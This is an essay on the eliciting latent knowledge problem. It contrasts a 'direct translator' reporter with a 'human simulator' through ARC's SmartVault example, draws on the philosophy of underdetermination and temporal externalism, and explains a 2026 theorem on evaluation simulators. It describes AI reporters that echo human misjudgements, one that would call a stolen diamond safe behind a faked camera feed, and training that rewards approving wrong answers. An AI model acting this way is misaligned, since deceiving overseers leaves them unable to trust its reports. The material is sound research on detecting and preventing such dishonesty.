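# Human Simulator or Direct Translator: Is There a Fact About Which Reporter Was Trained?

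## Two reporters that give the same answers in training

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a machine-learning model to report what it represents about the world, including facts that the people training it cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) stated the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Much of the difficulty is that a system trained to answer questions might learn to give either the answer that follows from what the model represents or the answer a human would reach from the available evidence. Humans write the training answers, and as long as those are correct, both ways of answering give the same results.

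In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano drew an earlier version of the contrast, between an "intended policy" of answering honestly and a policy of predicting what a human would say. Researchers still use this distinction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the problem in ARC's terms, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, treat simulating the evaluator as a way of generalising that perfect feedback does not rule out.

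### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators, and the right combination of them can stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI system works them.

The central part of that system is the predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. A search procedure checks many sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good by human standards.

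The weakness is that people judge only the forecast video. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a human to follow, and one that ends with a picture of a safe diamond may involve swapping in a fake or tampering with the camera. The search doesn't rule out such plans, since their videos look just as good. Christiano and his co-authors think installing more cameras is sensible but decline to rely on it, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat the extra sensors too. They also see something dangerous in an arrangement where the owner keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

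Their alternative is to ask questions. To predict correctly what a hacked camera will show, the predictor has to account for the hack somewhere in its computation, because the picture no longer depends on the room once the camera is hacked. The information the owner wants is therefore already inside the model. ARC's proposal adds a second output part (a "head") to the network, called the reporter. The reporter shares the computation that the predictor uses to work out the situation, and it answers questions in human language. If it answers that the diamond is gone, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

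ARC first considers the obvious strategy for getting the reporter's training examples, which is to have a weak AI operate the vault so that people can tell what happened from the video and the actions. Any tampering in these examples is blatant. Humans answer questions about them, and training adjusts the reporter until it gives the same answers. The developers hope that it will keep answering truthfully in situations too complicated for humans to label. Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible at first sight, because the predictor already understands the situation and the most natural way to answer may be to put that understanding into words.

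### What each reporter reads and what it computes

Whether the hope holds depends on how the predictor works internally, so ARC considers a test case in which the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows from each node to those that depend on it directly. It also gives the probability of each value of a node, given the values of the nodes that point to it. One node might represent whether a robber has entered, another the voltage on a wire, and another what the camera shows. Together, these probabilities determine how likely every combination of values is. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the nodes it has been given (the first part of the video and the actions), calculates the probabilities of the rest, and uses these to predict the second part of the video. The human does something similar after seeing the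 whole video and the actions, but uses a net with different nodes.

ARC grants that no real model is this tidy. It uses the test case to produce counterexamples. ARC wants a training strategy that works however the predictor reasons, so a strategy that fails for a predictor this simple doesn't meet that standard.

The direct translator reads the predictor's nodes and converts them into values for the human's nodes. In ARC's illustration, the human has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and checks which of the human's values covers its location. Then it answers the question from the human's nodes, just as the human would.

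The human simulator takes from the predictor only the first part of the video, the actions, and the forecast of the second part. It then runs the human's own inference on that material to work out what a human who saw it would believe, and answers from those beliefs.

Both reporters finish with the same step, and a little notation makes this plain. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, an idealised human who sees observations $\omega$ answers a question $q$ with

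$$\text{Answer}(q,\; P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)),$$

where $s$ ranges over the ways the world might be in the human's model and $O(s)$ is what one would observe in each. The human simulator computes exactly this, with $\omega$ taken from the predictor's forecast. The direct translator computes $\text{Answer}(q,\, T(z))$, where $z$ is the predictor's whole internal state and $T$ is the translation from that state into the human's model. The function that turns a picture of the world into an answer is common to both. They differ in where the picture comes from.

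An example with invented numbers shows how much this can make their answers differ. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and fed the camera a perfect false picture of it, through actions that don't look suspicious to a human. The human's net assigns theft a probability of 0.1 and a thief's chance of producing such a picture a probability of 0.001. A diamond that is still in the room always shows on camera. Before the human looks at the screen, theft with a perfect false picture has a probability of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, and an untouched diamond has a probability of 0.9. Once the screen shows a diamond, the probability of theft is 0.0001 / 0.9001, or about one in 9,000. The human says the diamond is there, and the human simulator repeats the calculation and gives the same answer. But the predictor has modeled what the actions do to the camera, and its nodes put nearly all their probability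 on theft. The direct translator translates this into an answer that the diamond is gone.

ARC also writes both reporters as short programs for the Game of Life, a world simple enough to specify completely. It is a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, and some patterns of live cells move around like objects. The predictor keeps a probability for every possible history of the cells. Humans in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, but they think in terms of objects. Suppose they ask how likely it is that a particular object is at a given place and time. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for that object and adds up the probabilities of all the histories that contain the pattern there. The human simulator takes only the cell counts from each history, works out how likely a human who saw those counts would think the object was there,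 and averages the results over all the histories.

In the Game of Life, the translation $T$ is a lookup table that could be written out in full, but nobody has written $T$ down for a realistic predictor. Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that they have "no precise way to specify what these functions should do", nor a general argument that such functions exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human's net each make good predictions because each corresponds to reality in some way, and that direct translation goes from the predictor's net to reality and from reality to the human's net. It is a separate question how well this works when the predictor's terms do not match human concepts. In the SmartVault examples that follow, the right translation is clear because the diamond is either in the room or not.

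### Five cases

The question throughout is "Is the diamond in the room?", and the predictor represents every case correctly. Humans have labelled only cases A, B and C.

| Case | Diamond | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | In the room | The diamond (camera working) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Stolen | An empty pedestal (camera working) | No | No | No |
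| C | Stolen | A crude photograph of the diamond over the lens, which the human notices | No | No | No |
| D | Stolen | A flawless false feed of the diamond | None | No | Yes |
| E | In the room | A false feed of an empty pedestal | None | Yes | No |

Case C is in the training set to rule out a reporter that only checks whether the image contains a diamond. Such a reporter would pass A and B but fail C. The human simulator still passes all three, because it predicts that a human would spot the photograph in C.

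D and E are divergence cases, in which the human would answer wrongly while the predictor represents the truth, and D is the dangerous one. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of 197 proposals submitted to a contest in early 2022, explains the difference between the two reporters by comparing a case like A with a case like D. The observations are identical in both, so the human simulator must give the same answer, while the direct translator can tell the cases apart. Case E shows that the human simulator repeats the human's mistakes in either direction, rather than having a general bias towards good news.

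C differs from D only in what the human can detect. In another example from the prize results, a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and a quarter of a second on the third. By the tenth attempt, it goes up between two frames of the video, so no viewer could notice. Almost nothing about the theft changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, and the direct translator gives much the same answer on both. The human simulator reports the diamond missing on the first nine attempts, then reports it safe on the tenth.

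### How many reporters fit the labels

The table lists two reporters, but more than two fit the labels. A reporter answers this question yes or no in each of the five cases, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible lists of answers. Three of the cases are labelled, so 2² = 4 of those lists fit the labels. In general, with $k$ possible answers and $n$ cases, $m$ of them labelled, exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the labels (*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, 2026). With yes/no answers and twenty unlabelled cases, that is over a million functions.

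| Answer in D | Answer in E | A rule that gives these answers |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes if the diamond is in the room (direct translator) |
| Yes | No | Yes if the human would conclude that it is (human simulator) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes if either of these holds |
| No | No | Yes only if both hold |

The "either" rule comes from ARC's analysis. If training rewards a reporter for answering quickly, the reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond will be in the room or that the human will believe it is. The "both" rule is more cautious. Whenever tampering succeeds, it would answer that the diamond is not there.

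Counting alone gives no reason to expect one of the four lists over another. If all 32 lists are equally likely at the start, the four that fit the labels remain equally likely afterward. Two of those four have "yes" in D, so the probability of a "yes" there is still one half. A cleverer guessing rule doesn't help on average, because whatever one guesses for D and E, one of the four lists matches both guesses, two match one, and one matches neither. This is a small instance of the "no free lunch" results in learning theory, which *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) examines. According to these results, every learning algorithm does equally well when performance is averaged evenly over everything that could be true.

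Actual training favours some functions over others, as ARC acknowledges. ARC sets aside reporters that answer correctly except in the year 2022, when they say "banana", because ordinary techniques for favouring simpler models would deal with them. Those techniques would not clearly exclude the four rules above, each of which can be stated in one line. There are also many possible human simulators, since a reporter can simulate a more careful or better-informed human than the one who wrote the labels. Such a reporter might catch the false feed in D and still miss a subtler one. ARC looks for penalties that would count against all human simulators, which means selecting the reporter by something other than the labels.

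### Identical loss

All of this assumes that the labels contain no errors. If they did, a human simulator would reproduce the labeller's mistakes and so match the labels better than a direct translator would. Christiano and his co-authors make the assumption deliberately, because they see many plausible ways to get the error rate low enough, such as asking only questions that humans are confident about and using a second AI to point out how a human answer might be wrong. They also expect that a training method that reliably found the direct translator with perfect labels would still work with a few wrong ones. In any case, perfect labels are the most favourable setting for the direct translator.

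Training uses gradient descent, which changes the reporter's internal parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far its answers differ from the labels. The loss depends only on the answers in the labelled cases. The two reporters give the same answers in A, B and C, so their loss is identical, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one gradient descent would find.

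Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an account for general readers, says that the AI will then decide for its own reasons or "just flip a coin". A tossed coin has landed on one side before anyone looks at it, so the comparison suggests that the reporter is already either a direct translator or a human simulator before anyone can tell which. Suppose that training has ended and the reporter answers correctly in A, B and C. No one has yet faked a feed well enough to fool a human, and perhaps no one ever will. Before D or E occurs, what makes this reporter one or the other?

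## Unknown fact or missing fact: which kind of inscrutability this is

Training may already have produced one reporter or the other, with the evidence so far not showing which. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and a better test might resolve it. The other possibility is inscrutability, where nothing makes the reporter one or the other, even when all the allowed evidence is in. In that case no test could help, because there would be no fact to discover.

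### Apples, emeralds and rabbits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (2009) illustrates underdetermination with a shopping bill. Someone has spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. She can't have bought six oranges, but if she bought some of each fruit, four combinations are possible, including one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. Only one of the four is in her bag, and anyone can find out which by looking inside.

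Nelson Goodman's "grue", from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), is a stranger example. An object is grue if it is green and examined before some future time $t$, or blue and not examined before $t$. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colours for an emerald first examined after $t$.

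"Grue" looks contrived to us because its definition mentions a time. Goodman replied by defining a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before $t$ and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before $t$, and bleen otherwise", so "green" would look contrived to them. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because we have a long record of making predictions with it. ARC's reporter that says "banana" in 2022 closely resembles grue. The human simulator is harder to dismiss as contrived, since its rule mentions no date.

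An emerald still in the ground already has a colour. The grue puzzle is about what colour we have reason to expect when we dig it up.

W. V. O. Quine's example in *Word and Object* (1960) goes further. A linguist is trying to translate a language that no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist later tries the word out and finds that the speaker assents to it when, and only when, a rabbit is in view. This evidence fits "rabbit", but it also fits "undetached rabbit part" and "rabbit stage", meaning a brief slice of a rabbit's life, because both are in view whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, apply the example to AI and stress that infinitely many candidates fit any behavioural evidence the linguist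 could gather.

Asking about identity doesn't settle whether "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits or rabbit parts. Suppose the linguist points at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to favour whole rabbits, but to ask the question, the linguist must already have translated the words for "the same as". A rival linguist can translate them as "belongs to the same rabbit as", and then a speaker talking about parts would also say "yes". Changing the translation of one expression makes up for changing the translation of another. Quine developed the point in "Ontological Relativity" (1968), where he also used "proxy functions" to swap all the objects a language refers to at once.

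Noam Chomsky objected that linguists are in the same position as physicists, whose theories also go beyond their evidence, so a linguist's failure to find a fact doesn't show that the fact is missing. Quine's answer rests on his view that there is nothing to meaning beyond what people's actual or possible behaviour could reveal. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quine, Willard Van Orman* explains his notion of a sentence's "stimulus meaning" in terms of the kinds of stimulation that would prompt a person to assent to it. If rival translations fit all of this behaviour, and meaning consists in nothing else, then there is no fact about which translation is right. Someone who thinks that brain states or causal history also help to fix reference can accept everything Quine says about the rabbit and still reject his conclusion.

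### How far two descriptions can agree

Grue and gavagai both involve descriptions that agree, but over very different ranges of cases.

| Range of agreement | Two descriptions that agree throughout it | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The cases examined or labelled so far | "Green" and "grue", said of emeralds | An emerald that someone first examines after $t$ |
| Everything that will ever happen | "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" | An animal with a heart and no kidneys, which never exists |
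| Everything physically possible | "Twice as hard to accelerate as this brick" and "twice as heavy as this brick in the same place" | A world with different laws of nature |
| Everything possible at all | "There is a rabbit here" and "there is an undetached rabbit part here" | Nothing |

The example of hearts and kidneys comes from Quine. He supposes that every creature with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa, to show that two expressions can apply to exactly the same things and still differ in meaning. The brick example relies on a law of physics that ties a body's weight to its resistance to acceleration, though the two could logically vary separately.

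The direct translator and the human simulator agree on the labelled cases. They will always agree only if no divergence case ever comes before the reporter. An absence of clever thieves wouldn't ensure this, since the reporter also has to answer questions about plans that the SmartVault never carries out. A single plan like D would separate them, even if the owner turned it down. Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator would leave the system with an incentive to tamper with the sensors whenever tampering could fool the human, so the search may well turn up such plans, and the two reporters would keep agreeing only by luck.

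The two reporters disagree in some physically possible cases. A perfectly faked feed may be very hard to produce, but it breaks no law of nature. ARC's test cases can include such a feed, because they only have to be consistent and physically possible, however unlikely.

The two reporters are much easier to tell apart than Quine's rival translations, which agree on everything a speaker has said or would say under any stimulation. The reporters give opposite answers in D, and an owner could stage D by taking the diamond out and feeding the camera a false picture. If the predictor represented the theft, answering that the diamond was still there would count against the direct translator, while answering that it was gone would count against the simulator of a human who sees only the video and the actions. The second answer would not rule out simulators of better-informed humans.

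Writers on AI sometimes describe this lesser problem in Quine's terms. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) discusses an image classifier that came to treat snow as a sign of a wolf, because all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. He considers this a case of the inscrutability of reference. But a photograph of a wolf on grass would distinguish "wolf" from "snow", whereas no photograph would distinguish a rabbit from its undetached parts. Rane and colleagues present a similar case as one in which a system's concept differs from ours, which assumes that there is a fact about what the system learned. Demichelis is right that nothing in the training photographs favoured either reading, but Rane and colleagues' description seems better because the two readings coincide only in those photographs.

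### An argument that there is no fact yet

If a divergence case would separate the two reporters, it might seem that we only have to wait for one. But the question was about the reporter now, before any such case arises, and there is a short argument that for now there is no fact to know:

1. Only facts that obtain now can fix what a reporter reports.
2. The only such facts are its answers so far and the labels.
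3. The descriptions "direct translator" and "human simulator" fit those facts equally well.

Therefore nothing now makes the reporter one rather than the other.

The argument is valid if we read "fix" strictly, so that a fact fixes the reporter as a direct translator only if it rules out the human simulator. Suppose the reporter is now a direct translator and not a human simulator. By premise 1, some fact that holds now must rule out the human simulator. By premise 2, that fact must be in the answers and labels. By premise 3, the human simulator fits all the answers and labels, so nothing rules it out, and the supposition is false. The same reasoning with the names swapped shows that the reporter isn't a human simulator either.

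Premise 3 is hard to dispute as long as an answer or a label is only a "yes" or "no" attached to a case. A million more labelled cases of the same sort would not help, because both reporters would get all of them right too.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which leaves out nearly everything about the reporter. Suppose a door lock has opened for one key and stayed shut for another, and no one has tried a third. There is still a fact about whether the third key would work, because the pins inside the lock have particular lengths. Similarly, a trained reporter's parameters have definite values, and it gets from the predictor's states to an answer by a definite computation, but premise 2 disregards both. It also disregards what the people who wrote the labels meant by them, and the possibility that the predictor's states are about the diamond and not just about pictures of it.

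A list of omitted facts refutes the premise, however, only if one of those facts favours one description over the other. The lock is an easy case because whether it accepts a key depends only on what it would do if someone tried the key. Calling a reporter a direct translator also makes a claim about how it arrives at its answers, and perhaps about what those answers refer to. Saul Kripke raised a related doubt about people, using a rule called "quus" that matches addition on every sum a person has done so far.

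### Can later answers settle earlier ones?

Premise 1 looks safer, because it seems odd that next year's events could affect what a reporter reports today. But some philosophers of language think that later events can affect what a word means now.

Their standard example comes from Mark Wilson's "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), which Reinikainen (2022) retells in *Meaning in time*. The inhabitants of an isolated island use the word "bird" for the flying things they know, all of which happen to be birds. One day an aeroplane passes overhead and they call it a great silver bird. In another version, the plane crashes in a remote part of the island, and they find it months later and call it a great silver house. When they learn that such things can fly, they conclude that some houses fly. Nothing differs between the two versions until the plane arrives, so what did "bird" apply to before that?

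Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, answers that what the word meant depends on what happened next. In his variant, an islander called Edwin believes both that only "aves" can fly and that all aves are living things. If Edwin first sees a plane in the sky, he calls it an ave, and when it lands and he finds that it isn't alive, he gives up the belief that all aves are living things. If he first sees a plane on the ground, he decides that it isn't an ave, and when it takes off he gives up the belief that only aves can fly. Either way he thinks he has meant the same thing all along, and Jackman agrees with him. On this view, which Jackman calls temporal externalism, "ave" always meant *flying thing* if events go the first way and *bird* if they go the second.

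Jackman offers it as an extension of views many philosophers already hold. Kripke argued that what a name refers to depends on the history of its use, Hilary Putnam that meaning depends on a speaker's physical surroundings, and Tyler Burge that it depends on how the speaker's community uses words. A person today can refer to Thales because a chain of earlier uses leads back to him. Jackman argues that if past use belongs to the practice a speaker takes part in, it is arbitrary to end the practice with the present utterance, since the next utterance will belong to it too.

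A later change in use determines what a word meant earlier only if the earlier practice left the new use open. This means that the new use keeps enough of the speakers' firmly held beliefs and applications, and that no competing use keeps significantly more. English speakers once called boys "girls" as well, and Jackman doesn't want to say that they were wrong, because the word later changed its meaning. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman adds that the view covers changes that people make for epistemic reasons, not pragmatic ones. By that standard, if developers retrained a reporter to suit a new product, the retraining would not show what its old answers had been about.

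To make the view precise, Jackman uses branching histories. Several futures may be open at a moment $m$, and each complete course of events that passes through $m$ is a history. Write $\text{ext}(w,h)$ for the set of things that a word $w$ applies to if history $h$ is the actual one. The extension of $w$ is settled at $m$ when

$$\text{ext}(w,h)=\text{ext}(w,h') \quad \text{for all histories } h, h' \text{ through } m.$$

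One of his examples, also adapted from Wilson, is a real name. Around 1820, naturalists began to use "Grant's zebra" for a zebra native to Kenya. They later named a different-looking zebra in what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra", and later still found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and shade into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, "Grant's zebra" would probably have covered the whole species. The Kenyan animals have striped feet, but the Zimbabwean ones do not. So "Grant's zebra has striped feet" was true in 1820 given the actual history, but false given the history in which the name came to cover the whole species. "Grant's zebra has stripes" was true on both histories, and Jackman counts its truth as settled even though the extension of the name was not.

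The reporter's answers in A, B and C are like the sentence about stripes. Its "yes" in A and its "no" in B and C are correct both as reports on the diamond and as reports on what a human would conclude. A temporal externalist can therefore accept all three answers as correct now, while leaving open what they are about. If the reporter later answers "no" in D and "yes" in E, it was reporting on the diamond all along, and if it gives the opposite answers, it was reporting on the human's conclusion. If no divergence case ever comes up, the matter stays open permanently. Jackman likewise accepts that if the islanders' word "ave" had died out before anyone encountered a plane, its meaning would have remained indeterminate.

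Reinikainen considers two other answers to the question about the islanders, and both treat the reporter differently. One is that "bird" had a single correct extension before the plane came, whatever the islanders went on to say. The reporter's answers in A to C would then already be about the diamond or about the human, but we wouldn't know which. For that to be so, premise 2 must be false, since the answers and labels don't decide it. Reinikainen rejects this option for words because it requires a meaning that settles every logically possible application, which no finite speaker could have. This is less of an obstacle for the reporter, because only a difference in cases like D and E matters.

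The other option comes from Hartry Field, who proposed that a word can refer partially to each of several things. "Ave" would refer partially to birds and partially to flying things. As Jackman explains the proposal, a sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "Some aves are tasty" is true. "All aves lay eggs" is neither, because it is true of birds and false of flying things. On this account, the answers in A to C are correct, and there is no further fact about which of the two readings they had. If the reporter later answered "no" in D, what it reports would become more definite from then on, with no effect on its earlier answers. Someone who takes this option keeps premise 1 and accepts the argument's conclusion.

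### Objections to temporal externalism

The most immediate objection is that the future can't cause the past, but Jackman replies that his view doesn't require it to. When a lottery draw picks someone's ticket, it becomes true that she bought the winning ticket last week, even though the draw didn't change the purchase. In the same way, later use makes a description of the earlier practice correct. This answer seems adequate, but it also shows how little the later event does, since the ticket was the same piece of paper whatever numbers came up.

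This matters when we want the meaning to explain something. Suppose someone says the reporter answered "yes" in A because it was reporting on the diamond. If that is true only because of how the reporter will answer in D and E, it is hard to see how it could explain an answer already given. Jackman responds that the externalism of Kripke, Putnam and Burge has the same difficulty, so someone who accepts their views has no special reason to reject his. Even if he is right, this doesn't help the owner of the vault, who wants to know what kind of reporter she has so that she can decide whether to trust it in D. Under temporal externalism, she can't find out until it has answered in D.

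Reinikainen distinguishes the claim that people in the future may understand better what an earlier word meant from the stronger claim that their use of the word determines what it meant. He thinks defenders of temporal externalism often slide from the first claim to the second. Jussi Haukioja suggests in its defence that temporal externalism would be true of a word if a speaker were already disposed to reconsider her use of it on learning how her community will use it later. Reinikainen replies that we would then need a way to tell whether learning this revealed a disposition she already had or gave her a new one.

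It may be impossible to tell whether a person's answer in case D reflects a tendency they already had or one that seeing D created. With a reporter it is fairly easy, because we can keep its parameters fixed while we show it D, so its answer comes from the parameters it already had. If we instead train it on D with a label, we change the parameters and may create the tendency we were looking for. The islanders example depends on this kind of change. Edwin's first sight of a plane alters which of his beliefs he holds on to, so the order in which he sees things affects what he ends up meaning. A reporter with fixed parameters that handles each case separately will give the same answer in D whether D comes before or after E, so the islanders are a better model for a reporter that is still learning.

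The preprint *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* argues against the view from Edwin's perspective. Edwin thinks his understanding of "ave" never changed, and the preprint argues that this requires a standing "meta-belief" that allows for events he could not have foreseen. The objection does not seem decisive, because in Jackman's account the continuing practice connects Edwin's earlier and later uses without his needing a belief about the future. The preprint also omits the part of the second story where Edwin watches the plane take off and gives up the belief that only aves can fly. Without that part, only the first story shows him correcting an old belief about aves, so the two stories look less alike than they are.

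Splitting causes more trouble for reporters than for islanders, because communities seldom divide neatly but anyone with access to a trained reporter can copy it. Jackman allows that if a community divided and the two halves developed a word in incompatible ways, the original speakers would have meant nothing determinate by it. Suppose that developers train one copy of a reporter further until it behaves as a direct translator in D and E, and train another until it behaves as a human simulator. If both count as continuing the original's practice, then by Jackman's rule the answers the original gave in A to C were about nothing in particular, but they would have been about something definite if the developers had made only one copy. It is hard to believe that what those answers were about depends on how many copies the developers made.

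If temporal externalism does survive all this, Premise 1 is false, but the owner is hardly better off. If the future is open, Jackman agrees that nothing has yet settled what the reporter's answers are about. If only one future is possible, or if several are possible but there is already a fact about which one will come, the matter is already settled and the owner doesn't know how. In that case, a reporter that will meet D and E has an unknown character, and only a reporter that will never meet a divergence case has no character.

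In a later paper, *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, Jackman notes that we treat past words as more definite than their use up to that time could have made them. If we are right to do so, then either future use helps to ground their meaning or meaning does not ultimately rest on use. Jackman prefers the first explanation. Applied to a reporter, the second would mean that something besides its answers makes it a direct translator or a human simulator, which denies premise 2. This is more promising for a network with fixed parameters, because its answer in D depends on parameters it already has.

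## What agreement in training proves: the 2026 impossibility theorem

The argument that there is not yet a fact about which reporter was trained rested on the premise that only the labels and the reporter's answers so far could determine this. Friedl and colleagues examine similarly restricted training strategies, which select a reporter only by how well its answers score. They prove that such a strategy may produce a reporter that copies its evaluator, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training.

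### Agents as maps

Friedl and colleagues work with causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets that also contain a decision, whose value an agent chooses, and a utility, which is the score the agent is trained to raise. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent sees that variable before choosing.

For the SmartVault, let $Y$ be whether the diamond is in the room, $J$ the evaluator's judgement about $Y$, $x$ the reporter's full input, and $R$ its answer. The utility is 1 if $R$ matches $J$, and 0 otherwise.

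A variable is observable for someone who has direct access to it when deciding, and latent for anyone else. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It became observable for Johann Galle when he saw it through a telescope in 1846. In ELK, the variables that matter are latent for the people asking the questions. Their feedback cannot depend directly on such a variable $Y$, so the diagram has no arrow from $Y$ to the utility.

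A policy is a rule for choosing an answer given the input. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as something larger, a map

$$\Gamma : \{\text{distributions}\} \to \{\text{policies}\},$$

which gives a policy for every way the probabilities in the diagram might change. An agent is robustly capable if its policy is the best possible under every distribution. One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. If the station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", a robustly capable agent that has learned of the fault stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

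### Honest answers and true answers

An answer is truthful if $R = Y$. It is honest if it is the most probable value of $Y$ according to the agent's own model of the world, so that answering $y$ is honest when

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{agent}}(Y = y \mid x) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\text{agent}}(Y = \hat y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } \hat y.$$

A football referee can be honest without being truthful, either because he lacks information or because he has a bad model. In the first case, he relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate and sometimes repeats a wrong offside call. In the second, he overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes.

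Friedl and colleagues show that honesty and truthfulness coincide when neither problem is present. If the inputs are enough to identify the true value of $Y$ and the agent is capable enough, its best guess will always be right. An agent rewarded for true answers would do best by giving the answer it considers most likely, which makes training on correct answers seem promising, but the reward actually comes from $J$.

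### One wrong label

An evaluation simulator is an agent whose answer always matches the evaluator's best guess. It is a human simulator when the evaluator is a person, but the evaluator could also be another AI system.

Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistakes learnable if, for some question under some training distribution,

$$\arg\max_y \Pr(J = y \mid x) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y \Pr(Y = y \mid x).$$

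In words, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given what the agent sees. Suppose the diamond is gone in a thousand training cases that all look the same to the reporter. If the human slips at random and labels 300 of them "yes", the best policy is still to answer "no", which matches the other 700 labels. If a false feed fools the human into labeling 700 of them "yes", the best policy is to answer "yes".

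By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is the evaluation simulator. The utility depends on matching $J$, so where the two best guesses differ, the optimal policy gives the evaluator's. A robustly capable agent follows this policy and, by an earlier result of Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, has an accurate model of the world. In those cases, it therefore gives an answer that it does not consider most likely. The earlier result covers almost all diagrams in which the agent's decision affects the utility directly and not through other variables. A reporter whose answers decide which plans go ahead might not meet this condition.

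In the vault example, suppose that someone adds case D, the theft behind a flawless false feed, to the training set, and the human labels it "yes". The direct translator now disagrees with one label in four, while the human simulator matches all four. The cautious rule, which answers "yes" only if the diamond is there and the human would think so, also disagrees with the label for D. But the rule that answers "yes" if either condition holds still fits every label, and it is right in E. It stops fitting only if E is added too and the human mislabels it.

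One wrong label therefore rules out the direct translator, but it doesn't show that the reporter is the human simulator. The proof of Theorem 5.1 has the same limit, because it shows only that the agent copies the evaluator under the training distributions. To conclude that the agent is an evaluation simulator everywhere, we have to assume that it also matches the evaluator outside training.

Christiano and colleagues don't think such errors are fatal, because a penalty that counts more heavily against the human simulator could outweigh them. Suppose each wrong answer costs 1, the human mislabels a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cases, and the direct translator gets exactly those cases wrong. If the human simulator's penalty is larger by $\Delta$, and training gives the penalty a weight $\lambda$, the direct translator has the lower total when

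$$\varepsilon < \lambda \Delta.$$

ARC's sample code sets $\lambda$ at 0.1. If $\Delta$ were 0.01, training could still select the direct translator as long as fewer than one label in a thousand were wrong. This would not be a counterexample to Theorem 5.1, because the direct translator gives up a little reward and so is not robustly capable in the strict sense. But developers have no reason to require an agent to be strictly optimal when the score is flawed.

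No one has found a penalty that reliably does this. If one exists, ARC expects the tolerable error rate to depend on how much data the reporter needs. A reporter that learns from 10,000 examples could tolerate any rate well below 1 in 10,000, while one that needs a billion examples might require a rate of about 1 in a billion, which ARC thinks people could achieve with enough care. ARC also suggests penalising an answer only when a human is confident that some alternative is better. Another suggestion is to use the loss gradients to find the few labels that push training most strongly towards the human simulator, so that people can recheck or discard them.

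*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests a different remedy, describing the evaluator to the model during training. The model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, and the researchers deliberately rewarded it for approving wrong answers, by an amount that depended on how suggestible the imagined evaluator was. One group of models saw the evaluator's suggestibility in each prompt. When the final test described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, these models approved 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions. However, the models learned to follow the descriptions closely in only six of the nine training runs. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, the method still trains an evaluation simulator, but one that can simulate different evaluators on request. Asking for a perfect evaluator would solve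 the vault's problem only if the model could also simulate one in cases that no human can label, and the arithmetic experiment doesn't test that.

### When every label is right

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes under any training distribution but makes some under another distribution. If the training strategy is indifferent among all the agents that are robustly capable in training, it may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

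The proof compares two utilities. One gives a point for the most probable value of $Y$ given $x$, and the other gives a point for matching $J$. They reward the same answers in training, so a policy that is optimal for one there is also optimal for the other. An agent that is optimal for matching $J$ under every distribution is therefore robustly capable in training by either standard, so an indifferent strategy may output it. That agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer whenever the evaluator errs.

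With the original labels in the vault, an indifferent strategy may therefore return the human simulator, the direct translator or either of the rules that combine the two. The theorem does not determine how likely each of them is.

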